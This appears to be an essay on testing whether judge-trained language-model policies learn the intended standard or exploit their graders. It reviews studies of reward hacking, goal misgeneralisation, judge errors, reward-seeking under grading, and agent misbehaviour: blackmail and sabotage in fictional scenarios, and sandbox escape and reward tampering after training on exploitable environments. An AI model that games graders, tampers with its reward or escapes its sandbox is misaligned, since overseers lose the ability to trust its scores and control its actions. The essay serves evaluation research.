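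An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so a raw success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also calculate a baseline, by counting how often the agent would collect an invisible coin. Transfer tests on language models need a similar baseline because an answer can meet some criteria by accident, as when an empty page earned 0.2 in the headache example.

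In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, so that the two goals disagreed, greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The equivalent in rubric training would be to score some questions with evidence that doesn't share the judge's biases. The game results don't show how many questions that would take. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a shortcut until the goal's position varied over quite a large area.

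### Four kinds of shift

A claim that a policy "generalises" can refer to at least four different changes. Suppose a policy was trained on single medical questions like the one about the headache.

| Shift | Example | What a lasting gain rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions | Another patient with other symptoms | Memorised answers | All three explanations |
| New subject | A question about chemistry | Habits tied to medicine, such as sending everyone to hospital | The standard, and any shortcut that works in every subject |
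| New task format | A conversation over several turns, or a task with tools | Prompt features that need one long written answer, such as a summary at the top | The standard, and judge errors that don't depend on layout |
| No judge implied | An ordinary message with no sign of a test | Behaviour that appears only when the policy expects a grade | The standard, and habits that have become automatic |

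As long as the training judge does the scoring, each of these shifts can rule out only a narrow version of the explanation that the policy learned prompt features or the judge's errors.

A gain that disappears is not conclusive either. The policy may have learned what good medical advice is but use tools poorly, which would be a capability failure. The developer can check for this by measuring that skill separately, for instance on tasks in the new format where no shortcut is available.

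Published tests often make several of these changes together. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trains health models on a reusable set of criteria and evaluates them on benchmarks including CSEDB, which differs from HealthBench in data source, task format and type of rubric. The method beat the other reward designs on CSEDB at both model sizes. This success is stronger evidence of generality than success under any one of the changes would be. If the gain had vanished, though, it would have been unclear which change was responsible.

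### Why the scoring must change too

The grid below shows invented gains for two policies. The first has learned the standard. The second has learned a confident, orderly way of writing that the training judge over-rewards everywhere and the reference judge over-rewards to a lesser degree. Each cell gives the first policy's gain, then the second's.

| Environment | Training judge | Reference judge | Fixed answers |
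|---|---|---|---|
| New medical questions | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.20 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0 |
| Chemistry questions | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.06 | 0.15 / 0 |
| Medical task with tools | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.04 | 0.10 / 0 |

The developer can't tell the two policies apart from the scores in the training judge's column, however many environments they add. Both policies' gains shrink in the same way in environments far from training, as one would expect with any skill. The developer needs a different scoring method to see that the second policy's higher scores don't reflect better quality.

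Better scoring in the training environment would not be enough either. CoinRun's scoring was perfect, because the program detected exactly when the agent touched the coin, and the agent still looked faultless until the coin was moved. The test therefore has to vary both dimensions of the grid.

Few studies fill in much of this grid. In the *Autorubric* experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch report two cells of a single row. Of 81 held-out prompts, the number with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 under the training judge but only from 25 to 26 under another judge. As with the average scores, part of that contrast may come from the freshly generated answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* fills in more of the reference judge's column. It trains policies on medical questions, then tests them on held-out questions from the same collection and on HealthBench. It does the same for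 science, with ResearchQA in place of HealthBench.

A new benchmark may still use the same kind of scoring. Wang and colleagues' self-praising policy beat its clean counterpart on Arena-Hard, which is graded by a language model.

### What transfer to fixed-answer tests proves

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, used both a training judge and tests with fixed answers. They had a large model turn about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question, while the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also saw the passage and the rubric.

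On held-out questions, the untrained model earned 26.1% of the available reward, a version trained on written answers earned 41.8%, and the policy trained on rubric scores earned 71.7%. The training judge scored all three, so these figures belong in the first column of the grid.

The rubrics in the judge prompt also listed expected keywords. An answer full of technical terms is more likely to match them, so part of the rise could come from vocabulary. Re-scoring the answers with the keywords deleted from the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

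Bhattarai and colleagues also tested the policy on four benchmarks with fixed answers. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains hard multiple-choice science questions. The last column gives the percentages as numbers of questions, based on the standard sizes of these tests.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.53% | 85.44% | 12 of 1,319 |
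| MATH | 50.06% | 52.88% | 141 of 5,000 |
| GPQA Main | 25.22% | 33.93% | 39 of 448 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.24% | 32.32% | 16 of 198 |

A judge's scoring preferences cannot produce these gains, so the policy probably learned something besides how to score well with GPT-OSS-20B. The GSM8K gain is small enough to be chance. Assuming the questions are independent, the gains on MATH and GPQA Main are nearly three standard errors from zero, and the gain on GPQA Diamond is just under two. Diamond is a subset of Main, so the two GPQA results are not independent evidence. All these results come from one training run.

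It is less clear what the policy learned. The untrained model scored no better than guessing on GPQA, whose questions have four options. It may have lacked the knowledge, reasoned badly, or failed to state its choice in a form the scoring program could read. *Is it RL or Data?* found that a reward for format alone can raise measured accuracy a good deal. Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that rubric training improves general problem-solving habits, which is plausible, but on these benchmarks they compare the policy only with the untrained model. A useful control would be a second policy trained on the same questions with a reward for format, or with each answer scored against another question's rubric. If that policy gained as much on GPQA, the content of the rubrics would not explain the gain.

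The benchmarks also don't measure the whole standard. The rubrics give credit for precise terms, caveats and links between pieces of evidence, while GPQA records only which option the model picked. The transfer makes it unlikely that the policy learned only shortcuts, but it doesn't show how much of the 45.6-point rise in rubric reward reflects real improvement. Bhattarai and colleagues say that judge-specific reward hacking remains possible.

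*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) has a better design for testing a change of subject. It rewards a model for beneficial traits and compares it with a baseline trained with the same amount of compute. The model rewarded for these traits did better on 9 of 10 health and mental-health evaluations, and 7 of the improvements remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Because health questions in the training data might have explained the result, the researchers trained another model with no health or science questions in the trait data, and its gains were similar. This rules out habits learned from health questions as the explanation, but the model may still have learned a general way of answering that graders of health answers like.

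### A rule learned in chat

Behaviours that still occur together when the subject changes can diverge when the format changes. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (November 2026) taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules and then rewarded it for breaking them. The rules formed a short *constitution*, a document describing how the model should behave. They required the model never to game an evaluation, to be honest, to avoid harm, to prefer America and to prefer six particular cheeses, the last two of which were easy to measure.

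The experiment had three steps.

1. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents about the rules, then on example answers that followed them, and finally by reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge of whether answers obeyed the constitution.
2. They trained it again on coding tasks that could be gamed, with up to 32 tool calls per attempt. Passing the tests earned the reward, whether or not the model had done the job.
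3. They measured cheating in two formats. School of Reward Hacks consists of single-turn tasks, mostly in ordinary language, whose prompts reveal an exploitable grading method, such as counting grateful phrases in a thank-you note. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

The rule against gaming, which the models had learned in chat, had already transferred unevenly after the first step. The character-trained models cheated less than the original model on the chat-like tasks in School of Reward Hacks, but about as often on Impossible-SWEbench, the part of ImpossibleBench that tests coding in real software repositories.

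The second step taught all the models to cheat. On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, which uses shorter programming problems, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Two character-trained versions, which differed in the reason their constitutions gave for the rules, reached 52% and 13%. Khursheed and colleagues draw no conclusion from this difference because repeated training runs varied so much. When they instead trained both versions on coding tasks that nobody had deliberately made hackable, as a control, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%. Coding practice alone therefore doesn't explain most of the cheating.

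The clearest comparison comes from mixing chat questions into the second step. In one condition, about a quarter of the generated text consisted of answers to constitution questions, which the constitution judge scored. In the other, the same number of ordinary chat requests replaced these questions, and the answers were scored for helpfulness. On School of Reward Hacks, the two models cheated on 26% and 24% of tasks with the constitution questions and on 37% with ordinary chat. The same training with constitution questions did not reduce cheating on ImpossibleBench, which has a different format.

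In chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided which School of Reward Hacks answers counted as cheating, and the same model had judged obedience to the constitution. In the coding tasks, a program checked whether the tests passed. Because the scoring method changed along with the format, some of the apparent improvement in chat could come from a style that Sonnet rates favourably.

Khursheed and colleagues had other models re-score samples from four of their measures. Agreement was high, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.88 and 0.99, and the comparisons between models did not change. But the four measures did not include the School of Reward Hacks verdicts. Having a judge from another model family score a few hundred of those answers would have checked these verdicts too.

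One of the re-judged measures was how often the model gave harmful answers in a separate experiment, where the researchers rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of these requests and the character-trained models to 60%. By step 120, the difference had nearly disappeared. The behaviour the original model learned depended on the request's format, spreading somewhat to requests rewritten as code but hardly to requests in plain language.

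These results come from one model with 20 billion parameters, and each constitution went through character training only once. The coding training also rewarded cheating in every environment, which worked directly against the rule. A failure under those conditions is weaker evidence that the rule was superficial than the equal rates on Impossible-SWEbench before that training began. Khursheed and colleagues acknowledge that constitution questions set in coding tasks with tools might have worked better.

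### Varying the format during training

Anthropic's experiments give some support to that idea. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work in fictional scenarios where they acted as agents with tools. The researchers attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. That training had been enough for models used in chat, but not for agents.

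One experiment added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions to chat environments for reinforcement learning. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for it. The model still improved faster on the agent scenarios, by a small but significant margin. As in the CoinRun remedy, the change varied a feature that had been constant in training.

An environment stops being a good test of transfer once the developer has trained on close copies of it. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios built like the test, misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, or to about 3% when the example answers also explained the model's ethical reasons. But training on these scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on measures kept out of training. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma,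 did equally well on the test and better on a broader automated assessment of behaviour. Most of these comparisons used example answers instead of rewards, but the same point applies to rubric training.

### When nothing suggests a judge

Some policies may behave well only when they expect to be graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking policy and one that has learned the standard can behave identically under observation, so good scores are not enough to tell them apart.

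Leaving the grader out of the prompt is a weak test, because the model may still suspect that one exists. Telling it that nobody is grading may not work either, since models can distrust such statements. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief through training. They took two copies of a model and trained one on invented documents in which graders reward a coding feature $f$ while another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. The other copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The *grader gap* is

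$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where $G_f$ means that the grader rewards $f$, $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other authority prefers the opposite, and the rate is how often the model uses $f$ relative to the opposite. If the model ignores both parties, the gap is about zero. If it always follows the grader, the gap is 100 percentage points.

The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The method also gave a sensible result on a model that outside researchers had trained to reward-hack, where the average gap for one coding feature was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The late o3 checkpoint was also tested on whether it would break a promise to finish a task, and its honesty depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded.

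If a policy was trained only on users' messages, ordinary messages at deployment hardly differ from its training prompts. The difference matters more when the training prompts announce an evaluation or have a recognisable style.

A policy that behaves well in environments that don't mention a judge may still not have learned the standard, because a shortcut can become automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, during training, began writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently picked up the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared, discarding three days of training.

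### Shortcuts that transfer

Researchers often take transfer across environments as a sign that a policy has learned what it was meant to learn, but a general tendency to exploit scoring can also transfer. The reviewer notes are a small example of this problem.

Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 reinforcement learning environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then ran the model in simulations of recent security incidents, with another language model simulating the tools. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated computer systems. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much in the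 security simulations.

The before-and-after comparison makes the added training the likely cause. Real tool use might produce different behaviour, and a set of 80 faulty environments is much worse than a normal training mix. But the result means that seeing the behaviour in a new environment is not by itself evidence that the policy learned the standard. A policy with this tendency would look for whatever the new environment rewarded, and it might well score highly if the training judge did the scoring there too.

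### When the task is ambiguous

An apparent shortcut may also come from an unclear task. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Minh Hoang, 2026) reports a repeat of an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess against a strong computer opponent. The prompt says that the model is being evaluated on its "ability to play chess" and that only a win scores. Astra used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final message.

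Minh Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short definition: the capacity to do the task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra used the engine in none of five games and lost them all. A search through 41 wordings followed, and the five most promising were each tested in ten new games. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" alone reduced engine use to one game in ten. With a linked definition that read only "Your own knowledge", Astra used the engine in three games in ten.

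Minh Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence of deliberate cheating than it seemed, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. The results also fit a model that exploits every ambiguity in its favour, because it too would stop once the wording became clear. Brendan Long, a commenter, adds that users need the intended behaviour before they know which phrasing will produce it. One could test between the two explanations by asking Astra, in a separate conversation, whether the original prompt permits an engine. If it answered no but still used one when given the task, ambiguity would be a poor explanation for its behaviour.

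Ambiguity can also come from the reward itself. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not settle whether colour or shape mattered, so the choice is a mistake only if the designers intended the agent to seek lines. Similarly, a rubric that has only scored single answers can leave it unclear what the policy should do in a conversation.

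This objection applies less to the coding tests of Khursheed and colleagues, who told the model in the prompt to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape its code to pass. A model that passed such a test anyway broke an explicit instruction.

### When a good policy should behave differently

Comparisons across environments can also raise false alarms, because the same standard may call for different behaviour in each. The headache policy should tell a worried user to seek emergency care now. If it has a tool for calling an ambulance, perhaps it should offer to call one. A neurologist who describes the same symptoms and asks for possible causes needs a list of diagnoses. Counting how often the policy mentions emergency care would make it look inconsistent, even though it had served both people well.

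Rubrics written for single answers cause a similar problem in conversations. If the policy names the warning signs in its first reply, it doesn't need to repeat them in its third, but a judge that reads only the third reply will mark the criterion as not met. The rubric therefore needs to be adapted to each environment by people who can say what the standard requires there, preferably before anyone has seen the policy's answers.

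Other differences have no such justification. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, but a standard against sabotage should not depend on the AI's name. Khursheed and colleagues' constitution has a rule against gaming evaluations that explicitly covers test suites as well as graders and checklists, so the rule applied to the coding tasks as much as to the chat.

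## Scoring the policy with evidence the training judge did not supply

Testing the policy in a new environment reveals little if the training judge still scores it. Other ways of scoring differ in how many of that judge's errors they share. The same model with a new prompt probably shares most of them, while checking against answers known to be correct avoids them all. Judges from other model families, panels of judges, judges that don't see the rubric, and people fall in between.

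### Another prompt or another model

Agents that report success without finishing their task make a good test of judges, because a program can check what the agent did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models on such cases, under five prompt conditions and three phrasings. It measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random false success and a random real one in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. On the benchmark tau2-bench, no combination scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. On AppWorld, where agents act through calls to software, GPT-4o's best score was 0.537, with a checklist that specifically covered agents that had only read data.

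The judges were also wrong in the same direction. When they compared false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admitted it had not finished, all 25 combinations of judge and condition scored between 0.18 and 0.30. Scores that far below 0.5 mean the judges regularly rated the false success higher. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3-70B come from three companies, but confident wording swayed all of them, so a developer who trained against one and checked with another would have found that they agreed.

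Swapping judges can still show whether a policy has learned one judge's quirks. In the retraining test in *QUBRIC*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the evaluation judge and one of the training judges.

| Training judge | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | PLawBench (legal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
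| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

If the policies had mainly learned to please their own judges, the one trained with Sonnet should have had an advantage here, but it came last on both parts of Arena-Hard and tied for last on PLawBench. This is good evidence that it did not mainly learn quirks peculiar to Sonnet, though it is not evidence against biases that all three judges share. The runs also went through the training questions only about once, compared with five times in the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, so the policies had less opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses.

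### A reference judge with ties to the training judge

A reference judge can influence a training run without taking part in it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the training judges learned to score from answers labelled by GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the reference judge. The training judges that reasoned before scoring also learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning.

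The late decline in reference scores mentioned earlier occurred with the smallest reasoning judges, which had 1.7 billion parameters. With judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores kept rising, and rose much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. Scores from both the training judge and the reference judge showed a large improvement.

The researchers then read 100 answers from one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B. In all of them, the model had avoided the user's task and added text that misled the judge into giving a high score. The researchers changed the reference judge's prompt several times, including adding rules against this behaviour, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

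The answers also misled GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard. The policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, a higher rate than Gemini 2.5's. Policies based on two Qwen models did less well there, so such behaviour does not always mislead a new judge.

A training judge's level of agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers did not predict what the policies trained on its scores would learn. The agreement figures below are corrected for chance, and 100 means perfect agreement.

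| Training judge | Agreement with GPT-OSS-120B | Policies' final scores from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics by GPT-OSS-120B | 89.7 | low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained only on its scores | 85.1 | low |

The two Qwen3-4B judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally well, but only the one trained on the reference judge's reasoning produced policies that the reference judge scored highly. Perhaps that judge had learned the reference judge's weaknesses as well as its skill, so the policy was in effect trained against the reference judge itself. The reference judge gave low scores to policies trained with the other three judges, which exposed the policies' reward hacking as intended.

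Longer reasoning by the judges also led to higher reference scores. Judges trained to reason in about 43 tokens allowed more severe hacking than those that used about 200, and judges that used nearly 1,000 produced the highest scores. Given what the inspected answers contained, we can't conclude from these scores that more reasoning produces better policies.

### A panel and the exploitation rate

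A panel makes it less likely that one model's quirks determine the result. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three companies. Each panel member read the same judge prompt as the training judge, so the comparison isolates errors of the judge model but can't detect an effect that the prompt's wording has on all the models.

Before training, the researchers measured how often candidate training judges disagreed with the panel's majority about the untrained model's answers. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in their experiments, wrongly passed 10.3% of all medical criteria and wrongly failed 6.8%. In science, it wrongly passed 19.8% and wrongly failed 4.4%. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly passed about 5% in each field.

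These figures describe the judges before any policy had adapted to them. To follow what happens during training, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training judge has newly passed. For question $i$ and criterion $k$, let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the judge passes the criterion now but did not pass it at the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. Let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With $w_{i,k}$ as the criterion's weight, the *exploitation rate* is

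$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the training judge newly passes three criteria for answers about headaches.

| Newly passed criterion | Weight | Panel members who reject it | Counts as exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to seek emergency care now | 5 | 0 | no |
| Names warning signs | 3 | 3 | yes |
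| Advises against driving | 2 | 2 | no |

The rate is 3/10, or 30%. It would be 50% if a majority of the panel were enough. Requiring unanimity makes the estimate conservative, but the estimate would still be too high if all three panel members were wrong about the warning signs.

The researchers calculated the rate on 300 held-out questions in each field.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
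|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, the policy earned most of its new credit for answers that no panel member accepted. The result also held for larger policies. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

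By the panel's scores, the policies trained with the weak judge improved at first. The medical policy's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 at step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. The science policy's score rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and ended at 0.353. Some of a policy's gain can therefore be real even when its exploitation rate is high.

The rate can also rise without the judge making more mistakes. If a steady number of criteria pass by mistake at each checkpoint and the policy stops improving, mistakes make up a growing share of the new passes. This probably explains part of the increase, since the panel's scores levelled off while the rate was climbing. Chance also raises the rate, because a criterion that fails at one checkpoint and passes at the next counts as new again.

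Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of the mistaken passes into three kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Judge error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for warning signs and what to do about them, but the answer only lists the signs |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The answer calls the headache "possibly serious", and the judge infers advice to seek emergency care |
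| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the link between a stiff neck and meningitis, but the answer discusses neck pain in general |

The most common specific mistake, at 32.9%, was accepting an answer that met only one of two required conditions. The judge prompt already included an instruction to fail such answers, so repeating it may not help. Splitting the criterion in two, one for each condition, would at least limit the undeserved credit to the unmet condition.

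GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric judging. However, both judges come from OpenAI, as do the models that described and sorted the errors, so judges from another company might fail differently.

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, which is partly why the researchers also developed a measure based on the policy's own probabilities.

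### Judging without the rubric

A panel that uses the training rubric can't detect a fault in that rubric. Removing the rubric lets the judges apply a broader standard. In the medical experiment with the strong training judge, removing it switched the panel's preference from the trained policy to the untrained model.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* used two rubric-free judges to evaluate a policy that rewrites search queries. During training, a judge scored the rewritten queries against a rubric, and a program checked whether the search found passages containing the answer. For the evaluation, another model answered each question from the passages the search returned, and the two rubric-free judges, Mistral-7B and one from the OpenCompass evaluation platform, rated these answers. This tests the queries indirectly, through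 the answers they lead to, which matters because a query can score well against the rubric without leading to a better answer.

With three passages retrieved, a policy trained on the search results alone had an average rating of 0.743, rescaled to 0–1, while policies whose reward included the rubric scored up to 0.755. With ten passages, the ratings were 0.753 and up to 0.762. These gains are about a tenth of a point on the original 1–10 scale. They are more credible because both judges preferred every rubric-trained policy to its counterpart, and because the share of questions with an answer among the top three passages rose from 71.9% to as much as 74.0%. That share can be calculated without a judge, although a similar measure was part of the reward.

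The paper also argues that the two judges scored independently because their ratings of the same answer differed, with an average standard deviation of about 0.12. But Mistral-7B's scores averaged about 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the OpenCompass judge. The standard deviation of two scores is half the difference between them, so this gap alone accounts for about 0.106 of the 0.12. Two judges with the same preferences could differ by nearly as much if one simply gave higher marks.

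### Comparison with people

People can check whether the reference judges are reliable enough to use as references. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and has a maximum of 100.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
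| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel, counting only unanimous rejections as fails | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' verdicts confirm that GPT-4o-mini is a weaker training judge than GPT-OSS-120B. The panel agrees with the experts no more closely than GPT-OSS-120B does, so when the panel and GPT-OSS-120B disagree, there is little reason to assume that the panel is right.

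In a separate comparison, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. The two results suggest that the panel members agree with one another more than they agree with experts, though the results come from different measures and different answers, and the experts themselves would not always agree. The experts marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison with them can't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps on a judge's scores.

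*QUBRIC* compared five judges with human verdicts on 100 answers and criteria.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 1 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 25 | 0 |

Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4 are about equally accurate but make opposite errors. Sonnet 4 is stricter, so it is the better reference for detecting undeserved credit. If Qwen3-235B supplies the training reward, a pass from Sonnet 4 as well adds information because Sonnet 4 seldom wrongly passes an answer. DeepSeek-R1 would add less, since it errs in the same direction as Qwen3-235B. The annotators saw the judges' verdicts and reasoning before deciding, which may have pulled their own verdicts towards the judges'.

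Before training, the search-query study used 100 expert-labelled examples to check that the rubric judge ranked good and bad rewrites correctly. The judge's prompt also included examples from this set, so a fresh set would have been a stronger test.

### Answers known to be correct

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) removed human judgement from the check by using problems with known answers. In the main experiment, a Qwen3-4B model solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K and then judged its own solutions. Training made the model more likely to produce the solutions it had accepted and less likely to produce those it had rejected. Zhou compared each final answer with the correct one, which never appeared in a prompt or influenced the training, and calls this comparison a *hidden anchor*.

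The model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could pass by mistake. After two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. When Zhou used the same method and data but rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's scores did not inflate, so the inflation came from using the judge's scores as the reward.

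**The limit on inflation.** Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is $a(1-m)+(1-a)f$. Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between the judge's score and the truth:

$$\text{gap}=(1-a)f-am\le 1-a.$$

Before training, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was 0.036, so the formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. This matches the measured gap, 0.716 − 0.209. After training, $f$ was 0.906 and $m$ was 0.035, which gives 0.716. The measured average over three runs was slightly higher, at 0.735, because the two error rates come from the run with the least inflation.

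| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The bound can't fail when it uses the policy's current accuracy, because a judge can't pass more than 100% of the answers, though Zhou describes it as falsifiable. The version in the table uses accuracy before training, so it could fail if training made the policy less accurate. The useful result is that the gap came close to its maximum when accuracy was low, so a judge's score most needs outside confirmation on tasks the policy usually gets wrong.

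With known answers, we can also measure how well other judges would have worked as a check. The figures below are the shares of wrong answers that each judge accepted in the run with the least inflation.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
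| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The policy trained on only one judge, but all the judges came to accept more of its wrong answers. The panel that accepted an answer only if three model families agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong ones, and was hardly stricter than Llama alone. The average over three runs was higher, at 65%.

If the three judges' errors had been independent, they would have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers after training (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Their shared errors raised this only to 55%, so most of the failure came from each judge being too lenient by itself.

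The judge was originally prompted to solve the problem independently. When it was told to work out the answer again and to reject the solution if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The same model, still able to see the policy's solution, now accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, or about one answer in this sample.

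A judge that really works independently will accept a wrong answer only if it makes exactly the same mistake. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems correctly, then

$$f\le 1-s.$$

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so if it works independently, it should accept no more than 7% of the wrong answers. The 1.2% acceptance rate is within this limit. When the judge was only told to work independently, it accepted 71.9%, about ten times the limit, so it can't have followed the instruction. On the full test set, a judge that did not see the solution accepted 1.0–1.2% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

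A new prompt for the same model worked far better here than a panel of three model families, because it changed how the judge reached its verdict. Changing the prompt is normally the weakest check among the kinds of outside evidence.

The method works only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou also had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and selected the programs a judge rated highest. When the same 1.7-billion-parameter model was the judge, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the pass rate on hidden tests was 0.588. Having it solve each problem first increased the gap to 0.637 because its solutions were mostly wrong. For an eight-billion-parameter judge, solving the problem first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227.

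The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly. A medical judge could list the warning signs an answer should include before reading the policy's answer, but it would still have to decide whether a different list is equally good. Nobody has shown that answering first works as well for answers like these.

Inflation doesn't appear in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. One run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

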